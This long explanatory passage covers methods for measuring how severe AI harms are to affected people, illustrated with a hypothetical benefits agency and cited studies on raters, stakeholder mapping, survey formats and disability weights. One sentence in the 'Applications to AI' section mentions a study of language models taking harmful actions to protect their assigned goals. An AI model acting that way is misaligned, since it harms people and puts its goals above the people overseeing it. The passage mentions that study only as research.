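Ratings differ measurably between groups of raters, but the difference is usually modest on average. The large gaps are on particular items, often ones that refer to a group's own history or daily life. People within a group also disagree a great deal. A ranking of broad AI risks may therefore change little if the public replaces AI researchers, while ratings of specific harms to a particular group are more likely to change when its members do the rating.

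These comparisons don't establish whose ratings are correct, because there is no independent measure of severity to check them against. Some studies use one group's ratings as the standard instead. Phutane and Vashistha treat the Indian participants' ratings as the "ground truth" for the Indian comparison, and Rastogi and colleagues count a classifier's verdict as a false negative when it passes an image that the diverse panel considered harmful. Under these definitions, a model that disagrees with the chosen group is wrong, whatever the reason. It is sensible to use the ratings of the people a comment attacks as the standard, but the researchers chose that standard before making the comparison, so the results aren't evidence that it is the right one.

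Raters' explanations can sometimes settle disagreements that their ratings alone cannot. One comment in the first ableism study claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. A disabled participant explained that many people who are legally blind still have some sight. Anyone can check that fact, and a rater who didn't know it had grounds to change their mind. Claude misread another comment, which objected to a slur against people with dwarfism. It rated the comment 6.6 for ableism, while disabled people rated it 1.33 and explained that the comment was criticizing the slur.

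No such fact would show whether the Americans who found "It's amazing how positive you are!" condescending or the Indians who found such remarks encouraging were right. Each group knew what the words meant and how they would feel about hearing them. The average of the two ratings would be 3.46, which reflects neither group's view.

Suppose the agency's claimants rate the harm from the fraud label as "very high" and its caseworkers rate it as "medium". The agency could ask both groups to explain. If the claimants report that other offices can see the label and the caseworkers did not know this, the gap comes from missing information, and the caseworkers should reconsider their rating. If the caseworkers already knew and think that shame matters less than money, collecting more ratings will not resolve the disagreement. The agency would then have to decide whose view of shame to act on and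 defend that choice to the claimants.

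## Finding the groups most affected

An agency can ask claimants to explain their ratings only if it has found the right claimants. Suppose the agency in the example draws 200 names at random from its 100,000 claimants. About ten of them will have had a payment held up in the past year, and about two will carry a fraud label. The expected number who have faced a wrongful repayment demand in that year is far lower:

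200 × (1/2,000) = 0.1

The agency would need about ten such samples to expect to find one person who has suffered the most serious harm. No sample of current claimants, however large, would include their children or anyone who has stopped claiming. So someone has to work out who these people are before the agency writes its questions.

### From a file to a list

Guidance on this step usually calls the people on the list stakeholders. An engineering standard quoted in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) defines them very broadly, as people or organisations with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project* even counts society and the environment as indirect stakeholders. This is fair for most systems, but an assessor can't contact either one directly.

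A more practical method is to follow one application through the agency and note at each point who acts and who is affected. A claimant sends in a form, and software gives it a fraud score. A caseworker opens the file and stops the payment. The household, including any children, now has less to live on. The agency may then demand money back or record a fraud marker that other offices can read. Other families hear about it and give up their own benefits. This gives five groups: claimants whose payments are late, claimants wrongly flagged as fraudsters, their children, caseworkers, and people who stop claiming.

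Even the wrongly flagged claimants are hard to list, because the agency does not know which of its flags are wrong. Its records show who appealed and won, but an innocent parent who paid back €20,000 without appealing looks the same in them as someone who cheated.

### Power, legitimacy, urgency and harm

The agency can't give everyone on the list the same attention, so it needs a rule for choosing. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) sets out four criteria. Power is the ability to impose one's will on others. Legitimacy is influence that seems justified even to the people subject to it. Urgency is how soon a claim needs an answer, and harm is how badly the project could damage someone's interests. The first three come from a 1997 article on management by Ronald Mitchell and colleagues. Gloria Miller, who writes about AI projects,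 combined them with harm in 2022. Under Mitchell's rule, anyone with at least two of the attributes is an important stakeholder.

The agency might score its five groups like this:

| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Yes: they can stop payments | Yes: it is their job | Sometimes | Low |
| Claimants with late payments | No | Yes: they are entitled to the money | Yes: the rent is due | Medium |
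| Wrongly flagged claimants | No | In dispute: the agency suspects fraud | Yes: the demand has a deadline | Very high |
| Their children | No | Weak: they have no claim of their own | Yes, but nobody reports it | Very high |
| People who stop claiming | No | Weak: they have no open claim | None that the agency can see | Unknown, possibly high |

Only the caseworkers and the claimants with late payments meet two of the first three criteria. The wrongly flagged claimants fall short because they have been accused of fraud. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of legitimacy as a general perception that someone's actions are proper, and a fraud marker destroys that perception. The agency's mistake therefore removes its victims from the list of people who could point it out. The children also fall short, because they have no claim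 of their own.

Adding harm as a fourth criterion brings in the wrongly flagged claimants and their children, who now meet two criteria, urgency and harm. Jauhar and colleagues reason in the same way about software that predicts whether people awaiting trial in India will commit crimes. The prisoners matter because the software could harm them directly and their claim is urgent, and civil society groups can speak for them. But people who stop claiming still meet only one of the four criteria, so they are included only if serious harm is enough by itself.

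Power is a particularly poor reason to include someone in judging how severe a harm is because, as Jauhar and colleagues observe, powerful stakeholders will always find their way in.

One objection is that a harm-only rule has no natural limit. Hopkins and colleagues, who want stakeholders to have "something at risk", repeat another writer's warning against making a basket big enough for all the world's misery. The rule is also circular, because the assessor needs some idea of how severe the harms are to choose the people who will judge their severity. The agency can get round this by starting with a rough guess and asking the first people it interviews who else was hurt. It should err toward including groups, because interviewing a barely affected group wastes a little time, whereas a group left out at the start has no opportunity to correct the mistake.

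### Active and passive stakeholders

The older criteria favour people who help run the system. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), which proposes a method for anticipating AI harms, calls them active stakeholders because they specify, build, deploy or operate a system and so influence what it does. The agency's managers, developers and caseworkers belong to this group. Passive stakeholders, in this case claimants, their children and people who have stopped claiming, may feel the system's effects strongly but contribute nothing to its development or operation.

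Active stakeholders can be found on an organisation chart, and they can often change the system when they notice a problem. *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects* (2022) addresses the separate question of which project actors are accountable for what conduct. The assessor has to search for passive stakeholders, who depend on somebody else to act on what they say.

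Active stakeholders can suffer too. A caseworker who has to demand €20,000 from a family whose account she believes may lose sleep over it. The groups also overlap when an agency trains its software on old files, because every past claimant has then contributed data. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about such indirect ties to AI, and they point out that many people contribute to AI systems simply by being online. A claimant whose file helps train the software has influenced it in a sense, but gains no power over it.

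### Using a language model to list the groups

Assessors easily forget people they never deal with. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, tried to correct this with a language model, GPT-3. They wrote a list of stakeholders for a hiring system by hand, including the applicant's family and future applicants. Using this list as an example, GPT-3 suggested stakeholders for four other systems, and the researchers refined the results. For each stakeholder and type of error, AHA! then produced a vignette, a short fictional scenario that ended mid-sentence with "you may be harmed because". GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers completed the sentences.

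This produced 4,113 examples, only 7% of which made no sense or described no harm. In the hiring scenario, the crowd's examples and GPT-3's each covered about 11 kinds of harm per stakeholder, and the two sets combined covered 13.6. Buçinca and colleagues also showed the results to nine responsible AI experts, seven of them from one large technology company. All nine found sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten about content moderators, and another said that an applicant's family and friends were probably often overlooked. A benefits agency could just as easily overlook a claimant's children.

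The interviews show that the method is useful for jogging people's memories, but not that the harms it suggests would happen. The crowd also had little experience to draw on, as only 15% of those who answered the question believed that AI had harmed them. AHA! gives no severity scores. When the subject came up, one interviewee asked who would assign them and whose values they would reflect. Buçinca and colleagues themselves recommend caution about automating decisions on which harms to deal with first.

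ECHO, which its developers revised in 2026, builds on AHA! but starts from five kinds of bias in AI systems, such as unrepresentative data or the use of a poor proxy. It has four phases:

1. GPT-4 receives an example list of stakeholders for a loan application and suggests a list for a new field. The researchers then shorten it.
2. ChatGPT-4 writes a vignette for each bias, and the researchers combine it with every stakeholder on the list.
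3. People and a language model read the vignettes and choose up to two harms for each from a fixed menu, based on the harm types of Shelby and colleagues. (Harms to a whole social group have their own question.)
4. The answers go into an ethical matrix, a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each bias. Each cell holds the harms that at least half of the readers chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half.

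A second version of the matrix highlights harms that readers chose unusually often for a particular bias. For the benefits agency, a vignette might put the reader in the place of a parent whose income the software wrongly guessed from a postcode. The cell might then contain "economic loss".

Tantalaki and colleagues tested ECHO on disease diagnosis and hiring with 251 students and ChatGPT-4, and got about 16 answers per vignette. The students were mostly computer scientists aged 18 to 25 who had attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios with no violence in them. The evidence that different biases lead people to expect different harms is weak. The study ran eight statistical tests, one for each stakeholder in each field, and only the test for marginalised patient groups met the usual 5% threshold.

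ECHO records which harms people find plausible, not how severe those harms are. In the vignette about a diagnostic system with unrepresentative data, 60% of answers about the patient included diminished health and well-being, compared with 67% of answers about the system's developer. If these figures measured severity, they would mean that the developer suffers more than a patient with a missed diagnosis, which presumably nobody in the study believed. A severe harm would also usually drop out of the main matrix if only two of 16 readers chose it. Tantalaki and colleagues keep a full table of the answers partly for this reason, and leave severity and likelihood to later discussion among experts and stakeholders.

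How the list of roles is shortened in the first phase deserves as much attention as the matrix. GPT-4 suggested many roles, and the researchers kept four for each field, partly for practical reasons. For hiring, they kept the applicant, marginalised applicant groups, the developer and the company. Half of these are active stakeholders, and the applicant's family is missing. An agency that uses ECHO should therefore keep the model's full list and record why it removed each group.

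### Searching the data for groups nobody listed

Another approach is to look first for people whom a system treats badly, then ask who they are. An audit normally compares a system's errors between groups chosen in advance, such as women and men. The auditor may choose the wrong groups, and there can be too many combinations to check. For example, 24 yes-or-no identity labels produce 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, possible combinations, most of which contain nobody.

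Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Centering the Margins*, looked for statistical outliers instead of listing combinations. They took the idea from disability studies, where scholars argue that people further from the norm face more adversity. They used 20,589 comments from news sites, which annotators had labelled for toxicity and for mentions of 24 demographic groups. An algorithm compared how tightly each comment was surrounded by similar ones with how tightly its neighbours were, and picked out the most isolated 5%. The researchers ran it once on the groups a comment mentioned, once on its wording and once on how much its annotators disagreed, each time identifying outlying comments rather than outlying annotators.

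They then checked whether toxicity classifiers made larger errors on the outliers. For comments that mentioned unusual groups or combinations, Google's Perspective had a mean squared error of 0.049 when it rated attacks on identity, compared with 0.029 for all other comments:

(0.049 − 0.029) / 0.029 ≈ 0.69

The error was therefore about 70% larger. To compare outliers with ordinary demographic groups, Raman and colleagues weighted such gaps by how common each type of abuse was and added them up. For Perspective, the total was higher for the outliers than for most single groups or pairs of groups. The outliers mentioned an average of 3.7 identities, compared with 1.53 for other comments. They included more than half of the comments that mentioned Hinduism, bisexuality or physical disability.

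The result was less consistent for the other two classifiers. One of them did slightly better on these outliers than on the rest, but did poorly on unusual wording. Outliers based on disagreement were not very useful, since they seem to have been comments that most people considered harmless. The method finds outliers in any data because the researchers fixed their share at 5%.

The benefits agency could try something similar with its files. Suppose it has 100,000 files and held up payments on 5,000 of them in a year, including 600 of the 5,000 most unusual files. That is 12% of the unusual files, compared with 4.6% of the rest. Staff could read some of the 600 and might find that many belong to parents who share custody or do seasonal work, two groups nobody had listed. This would show whose payments the checks delay most often, but the agency would still have to ask these parents how bad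 the delay was.

A fraud investigator might also want a list of unusual claimants, so the agency would need to keep it from the people who select files for checks. Raman and colleagues warn that the technique can do great harm. Analysts often use it to delete unusual cases from training data, which makes a model even worse for the people those cases describe.

They suggest testing the method next on data without demographic labels. In their image study, Rastogi and colleagues instead fixed their 30 groups of raters in advance. This ensures that each group has enough raters, but it can't reveal a group that the researchers hadn't thought of.

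### People who are hard to identify

Some people do not know that a system has judged them. A claimant whose money arrives three weeks late may blame a busy office, although software selected the file. Hopkins and colleagues note that people often encounter AI passively and see little of what happens behind it. Ajmani and colleagues treat being informed as the lowest level of participation, below consent and agency, and consider it extremely difficult to inform everyone indirectly tied to a system.

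The agency stores these claimants' scores, so it could find them in an afternoon, but a regulator or a claimants' association could not. The agency also has the most to lose from finding people it has harmed, which is a good reason to let an outside body demand a list of them. Interviewers would then have to tell claimants that software had scored them, which could change how the claimants rate the delay.

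Other groups exist only because an algorithm sorted their members together. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri see privacy law shifting its focus from the individual towards group harm, since data-driven practices also affect neighbourhoods and communities. A neighbourhood has a name and perhaps a residents' association. But if software treats everyone who has moved twice in a year and applies late at night as one risk class, those people have no name, no association and no way of recognising one another. Milano and Prunkl describe this fragmentation.

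Only someone with access to the software's output can identify the people in a risk class, and they may have little in common besides their score. They can help establish how many people the software affects and what it does to them. But one may have savings while another has three children and no savings, so there is no reason to expect them to agree on how serious a late payment is. The agency would do better to choose people from the risk class based on their circumstances than to look for a spokesperson.

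Finally, a broad category can hide a small group that suffers most. Suppose 20,000 of the agency's claimants are single parents, and ten of them receive a wrongful demand in a year. That is 1 in 2,000, the same as for all claimants, so an audit of single parents would find nothing unusual. But eight of the ten could come from the 1,000 single parents who were born abroad:

8 / 1,000 = 1 in 125

2 / 19,000 = 1 in 9,500

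ECHO's single row for "marginalised applicant groups" could hide a difference like this, and so could inviting "single parents" to a consultation and hearing only from those who came. Searching every combination of traits creates the opposite problem, because some small groups will look badly treated by chance. But with eight families, the agency's staff can read every file and look for the same mistake in each, so they don't have to rely on statistics.

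## Question formats for eliciting severity

Once the agency has found the people it wants to hear from, it can ask them to rate each harm on a scale, pick the worse of two harms, or say how much of one harm would be as bad as another. Ratings show how serious people think each harm is, a series of choices ranks the harms, and trade-offs give an exchange rate between them. The agency in the example needs an exchange rate because late payments and wrongful demands each cost its claimants €1 million a year, but exchange rates are also the hardest of these answers to get.

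### Rating scales

In most of the studies described so far, people read a description of a harm and chose a severity level, and the researchers averaged the answers. This is quick, and because people rate each harm separately, the agency can add a new harm later without asking about the old ones again.

People apply the levels of a rating scale inconsistently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had US crowd workers rate 3,207 English words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Some terms came up twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of these cases the same worker gave a different rating the second time, and the average difference was 1.27 points. Descriptions of harms are longer and probably harder to rate consistently.

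People also differ in how they use a scale. Some choose only the two ends, some stay near the middle, and others cluster their answers around one or two scores. If only one person in a sample has been given a fraud label, and that person never rates anything above "high", the label will look less serious than it is.

Familiar examples can give the levels a more stable meaning. *Particip-AI* (2024), a survey about future uses of AI, used jaywalking, theft, arson and terrorism as examples for its levels of harm. But these are crimes, which differ in intent as well as damage. Both arson and a wrongful repayment demand can leave a family without a home, yet few people would compare a caseworker to an arsonist. Examples that describe consequences, such as "has to borrow for a month", would suit the agency better.

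### Separating scale use from judgement

A low rating can mean that someone considers a harm mild or that they avoid high scores. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose a model that separates these two explanations. In the model, each item i has an unobservable true severity V_i. Rater j perceives it as V_ij = f_j(V_i), where f_j represents the rater's perspective, which is partly shaped by lived experience. The rater then turns this perception into a score S_ij. The probability of a score of k or more, P(S_ij ≥ k | V_ij), never falls as perceived severity rises, but the level of perceived severity at which it rises can differ between raters.

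The researchers call a rater "responsive" if their scores follow severity, and they measure this in two ways. Because true severity can't be observed, both measures need a reference that labels each item as safe or unsafe (or, for the agency, as serious or not).

Monotonic precision area measures whether each step up the scale means something. Suppose a claimant rates 40 harms and puts ten at each of four levels. The reference labels as serious 1 of the ten she rated "low", 2 of the "medium", 6 of the "high" and 9 of the "very high". The shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Adding up the increases between every pair of levels and dividing by the largest possible total, which is 4 on a four-level scale, gives:

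(0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.70

If the share fell from one level to a higher one, the drop would count against her.

Weighted recall area measures whether she can tell serious harms from the rest. It is the probability that a randomly chosen serious harm has a higher score than a randomly chosen harm that isn't serious, with ties counted as failures. Her 18 serious and 22 other harms make 396 pairs, and her scores put 309 of them in the right order:

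309 / 396 ≈ 0.78

The two measures can differ widely. A claimant who used only "low" and "very high" and always agreed with the reference would have a perfect weighted recall area of 1 but a monotonic precision area of 0.25, because she left the middle of the scale unused.

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to DIVE, the image dataset with 30 groups of raters, first using the verdicts of raters trained in safety policy as the reference. Against this reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas, although their weighted recall areas were similar to other groups'. For sexual images, for example, the monotonic precision area was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for White raters, while the weighted recall areas were 0.62 and 0.64. Higher scores from Latinx raters were therefore a weaker sign that an image broke the guidelines more seriously.

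The researchers then replaced the policy raters' verdicts with those of the crowd, excluding the group being examined. Although no ratings had changed, the Black groups now came last on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a crowd's judgement may miss what historically marginalised groups perceive, while the guidelines may have covered it.

The choice of reference therefore largely determines whose judgement counts. If the agency measured its claimants against its own caseworkers, a claimant who knew more about fraud labels than the caseworkers would look like a poor rater. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups. But they also recommend choosing the most responsive raters within each group, which would favour the members who agree most with the reference.

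The model also assumes that a single true severity influences everyone's judgement in the same direction. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that disabled raters in India and those in the United States ranked the comments about being positive and about a partner's love in opposite orders.

### Choosing the worse of two harms

Paired comparisons remove differences in how people use rating scales, because they have no scale. A person reads descriptions of two harms and says which is worse, so someone who avoids extreme scores and someone who favors them can give the same answer.

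One person's choices give only an order, but the choices of many people also give distances. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each harm i has a score s_i, and the probability that a person judges i worse than j is:

P(i judged worse than j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

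A computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With two harms, the calculation fits on one line. If 75% of claimants judge a wrongful demand worse than a late payment, the odds are 3 to 1, and the difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

s_demand − s_delay = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The model can also predict choices that nobody has made yet. Suppose the odds that a claimant judges the demand worse than the delay are 3 to 1, and 60% judge the fraud label worse than the delay, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The model then predicts odds of 3 / 1.5 = 2 to 1, or about 67%, that a claimant judges the demand worse than the label. If only 45% do, a single severity scale doesn't fit these claimants' judgments, and the agency should look at the individual choices.

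The distances between scores come entirely from disagreement. If 51% of people judge one harm worse than another, the formula gives the two almost equal scores. That makes sense if people find the harms hard to tell apart, but the same split could occur if about half are certain that shame is worse than debt and the rest are just as certain of the opposite.

Asking each question twice helps to distinguish claimants who find two harms equally bad, who should often switch their answers, from claimants in two opposed camps, who should not. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), 1,649 US adults chose between values for AI systems, such as safety and honesty, and saw every pair in both orders. On average, they made the same choice both times for 79% of the pairs. They took about nine seconds longer over pairs on which they switched, which suggests that they were torn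 rather than careless.

Bradley-Terry scores also have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the scores can't show whether even the worst harm on the list is serious. Long lists are also a practical problem because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of harms.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling needs fewer questions than asking about each pair separately. A person sees several items at once, usually four, and picks the two extremes, which for harms would be the worst and the least bad. If someone picks A as the worst and D as the least bad, A is worse than B, C and D, and D is milder than B and C. That settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. A harm's score is the percentage of times people picked it as the worst minus the percentage of times they picked it as the least bad.

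Kiritchenko and Mohammad also collected best-worst judgements for their 3,207 terms, using the same total number of answers as for the rating scale. They randomly split each set of answers in half, ranked the terms from each half and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% of the answers that the rating scale needed. The gap was much wider for complicated phrases, such as positive phrases with a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

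This is good evidence that best-worst rankings are easier to reproduce, but not that they are more accurate, since nobody knows the true order. Four descriptions of harms also take longer to read than four words, and the study didn't measure how tiring the task was. A harm's score depends on which other harms are listed. If the agency added ten trivial harms, people would pick the late payment as the least bad less often, and its score would rise even though late payments were no worse than before.

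### Naming a sum of money

A question that asks for an open-ended number sets no upper limit on how severe a person can rate a harm. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content, showing each person half of them. For each kind, participants entered how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it first. In every country, severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest kind of content to the worst, which a five-point scale could not have shown.

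Without an upper limit, some answers were absurd, including one fine of 10¹⁷. The researchers capped the top 5% of answers and then rescaled each person's amounts to the same maximum. This made answers comparable across people, but it also removed any real difference between someone who found all the content appalling and someone who found it all fairly harmless.

The fine people choose also reflects how much blame they assign. A claimant might want a small fine for an honest clerical error that made her lose her house and a large one for a malicious fraud accusation that had no consequences. To set priorities, the agency needs to know how bad the damage is, regardless of who is at fault.

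### Trade-offs

Trade-off questions ask people to give something up. Health economists use one called the time trade-off to value states of health. A person imagines living ten years with an illness and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is seven, that state of health has a value of 7/10 = 0.7.

The agency could ask how many months of late payment would be as bad as a fraud label. Someone who answers "six" has measured the harm of the label in months of delay. But a month of waiting is worse for a household without savings, so a poor claimant and a comfortable one who dread the label equally would give different numbers. Some people would also accept no delay at all, so the agency couldn't use their answers to convert one harm into the other.

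A person trade-off compares numbers of people instead. The question might be how many late payments the agency would have to prevent for that to be as good as preventing one wrongful demand. This is almost exactly the choice the agency faces, with 5,000 late payments and 50 wrongful demands a year:

5,000 / 50 = 100

If either reform would prevent every case, a claimant who answers above 100 wants the agency to tackle the demands first, and one who answers below 100 wants it to tackle the delays first.

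The answers can be hard to interpret because attitudes to inequality may influence them, as Salomon, Vos and colleagues point out in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). A claimant may answer "500" because a wrongful demand is terrible for the family, or because she thinks nobody should be ruined to spare others an inconvenience. The second reason is about fairness, not gravity. An agency can use the answer either way to decide what to do, but it shouldn't record it as a measure of gravity alone.

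### How disability weights are made

The largest attempt to turn such answers into severity figures is the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the health lost to different diseases and injuries worldwide. It gives every health state a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death). Multiplying the weight by the number of people in that state gives the years of healthy life lost in a year.

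According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts produced the first large set of weights, relying partly on person trade-offs. Critics objected to both the small panel and the method. For the 2010 round, Salomon and colleagues surveyed the general public, interviewing 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered online.

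Participants read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier. A typical participant answered 15 such questions, and the descriptions in the household surveys had at most 35 words. The researchers asked about health rather than quality of life because they expected money and social support to affect quality of life more.

The researchers analysed 379,492 answers with a probit model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic. This gave the distances between 220 health states but not the positions of 0 and 1 on the scale. To set those two points, the researchers also had some online participants compare programmes that would save lives with programmes that would prevent illness, a form of person trade-off.

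| Health state | Disability weight (2012) |
|---|---|
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.756 |
| Severe multiple sclerosis | 0.707 |
| Migraine | 0.433 |
| Blindness | 0.195 |
| Amputation of one leg, with treatment | 0.021 |
| Mild anaemia | 0.005 |

Each country's results correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except Bangladesh's (0.75). Including each survey in the pool raises these figures a little, but the online and Tanzanian surveys correlated at 0.89 with each other, despite a very large gap in education between their respondents.

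Two sets of severity weights can correlate highly and still differ in ways that matter. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, 37,318 people answered similar questions. The Japanese weights correlated highly with the international ones, but 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two. Such differences would hardly affect a ranking, but they could double or halve the estimated burden of a disease.

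Small changes to the descriptions had even larger effects. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden and rewrote 30 descriptions. The new description of complete hearing loss mentioned difficulty in communicating and relating to other people, and the weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. For every 1,000 people with the condition, this raised the estimated annual loss from 33 to 215 years of healthy life. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296.

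Most respondents presumably learned what deafness is like from that short description. Someone had to know that it should mention isolation, and deaf people were more likely than most to know this. An agency that lets the public make the comparisons may therefore still need claimants to write or correct the descriptions.

Converting the paired comparisons to the 0-to-1 scale can also fail. The comparisons of health programmes didn't produce valid answers in the four European countries, so the researchers reused answers from the earlier round. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, avoided the problem by including "full health" and "being dead" among the items in the pairs. The agency could similarly add "no harm" and "the family loses its home" to its list.

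### Applications to AI

Nobody seems to have produced a table of weights for AI harms comparable to the disability weights, but researchers have tried parts of the method. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) applies the Bradley-Terry model to a language model's choices within 231 pairs of harmful outcomes. The scores therefore describe the language model's judgements, not those of people who might suffer the harms. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) infers which ethical principles people value most from their choices between hypothetical AI systems, but it does not ask them how bad a particular harm is.

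*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, by Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), is the closest match to the benefits agency case. They asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom whether a public servant or an AI program should decide on benefit claims. The program was faster but wrongly rejected more claimants (for example, one week faster with 5% more false rejections). Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program).

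In a US sample of 506 people, a week's gain in speed made up for 2.4 percentage points of extra false rejections. In a UK sample of 739, it made up for 5 points. The British seem twice as tolerant of mistakes until one looks at the waiting times in the questions, which were eight weeks in the US version and four in the UK version. One week is 12.5% of the first wait and 25% of the second:

2.4 / 12.5 ≈ 0.19

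5 / 25 = 0.20

For each 1% cut in waiting time, the two samples accepted nearly the same increase in errors. People may have judged the time saved as a share of the wait, although the two samples also saw different ranges of errors. People may therefore answer a question about a "one-week delay" differently depending on how long they think the normal wait is.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, by just under 6 points out of 100 in both countries. Some of this could be a general dislike of AI, since even a program that was no faster and no less accurate scored slightly below 50 in the UK. In a third study, 800 Americans therefore compared pairs of AI programs instead of a program and a public servant. Among those who answered for themselves, claimants gave accuracy 9.1% less weight than non-claimants did, and speed 50.6% less. This gives the agency some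 reason to expect claimants to put wrongful decisions further ahead of delays than taxpayers would, though a false rejection is not the same as a demand for €20,000.

### What the wording changes

A question can ask about harm to the respondent or to somebody else. In DIVE, groups' answers were closer together when people estimated how others would react, but this did not show whether they understood those others. Dong and colleagues tested this directly by asking claimants and non-claimants to answer as the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK. UK claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Paying UK participants for accurate guesses did not remove the non-claimants' error, and there was no credible evidence that knowing a claimant or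 having claimed other benefits reduced it. The errors are small on a 100-point scale, but an agency that wants to know what claimants think should ask claimants for their own views.

Answers also depend on whether people have experienced a harm or are imagining it. People who have experienced it can fill in details that a description leaves out, while people imagining it rely on the wording, as the weights for hearing loss show. Asking people to recall their experiences before they rate a harm can also raise their ratings, as the AXLE experiment suggests. The agency could therefore ask about experience at the end and report the answers of people with and without it separately. Giving ratings first could then affect what people remember, as in the study of toxic comments, but the agency can check some of their answers about experience against its files.

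The effect of asking for reasons is less clear. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants judged whether various uses of AI were acceptable, weighed the harms and benefits explicitly, and then judged again. Overall, the change fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .068). Acceptance of an AI lifestyle coach fell, while people became more confident in their judgements of AI medical advice. If the agency asks for the number before the reason, it can still compare that number with answers from people who give no reason. The reasons can then show whether a claimant who ranks the fraud label last has misunderstood who can see it or doesn't care.

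### A specimen questionnaire

The agency could combine several formats in one short form. With only three harms, a single best-worst question gives each person's full ranking. The trade-off question starts at 100 late payments, the point at which the agency's priorities would switch. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, an earlier version of their paper, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) describe giving participants two extreme examples to practise on. An interviewer could do the same here. The order of the harms should vary from person to person.

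**Introduction.** We would like to know how bad three problems would be if they happened. Please ignore how likely they are. The staff who decide on your benefits will not see your answers.

- **Late payment:** The agency checks a file and holds up a payment for three months. The household borrows to cover rent and food and pays €200 in fees. It then gets all the money.
- **Wrongful demand:** The agency wrongly orders a household to repay €20,000 in 24 monthly instalments. The household may have to sell its car or home. An appeal can take years.
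- **Fraud label:** The agency wrongly records somebody as a possible fraudster. The person loses no money. Other offices can see the record, and the person cannot find out who has read it.

**Questions**

1. How serious would each problem be for you and your household? (Low, medium, high, very high, or can't say)
2. Which of the three would be the worst for you, and which would be the least bad?
3. The agency can prevent either one wrongful demand or 100 late payments, each in a different household. Which should it prevent? (If you chose the demand, would you still choose it over 1,000 late payments? If you chose the late payments, would you still choose them if there were only 10?)
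4. What was your main reason for your answer to question 2?
5. Has the agency harmed you or someone close to you in a way that we have not described? What happened?
6. Which of the three problems, if any, have you or your household had, and when?

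## Consulting affected communities

Claimants may not want to tell the agency that wronged them how serious the harm was. Consultation means asking them with the help of people they trust, such as a claimants' association. It can be a survey, a workshop, a writing exercise or a panel that meets for several days. A survey can produce a severity level for each harm. Workshops and writing exercises mostly produce lists of harms and reasons they matter, and panels produce priorities.

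### From first contact to reporting back

Before it contacts anybody, the agency should read the complaints, appeals and letters it already has. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that a common complaint at their 2023 workshop with affected communities was that funders keep paying for research to identify harms communities already know about, when the money should go to addressing those harms. But letters rarely compare harms. A parent who writes about a repayment demand won't usually mention whether a fraud label would have been worse, so a consultation should concentrate on asking people to make such comparisons.

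The agency could approach a claimants' association or a debt-advice charity. It should explain at the outset which decision it has to make and when, what it can still change, and what it will pay. One workshop participant said that researchers had listed their organisation as a collaborator in a funding proposal without ever contacting it. The workshop report recommends paying community partners directly, agreeing on everyone's role at the start and letting community members help design the questions. This could also improve the severity ratings, because a claimants' association might know, for instance, that an unannounced delay does far more damage than one the household can plan for.

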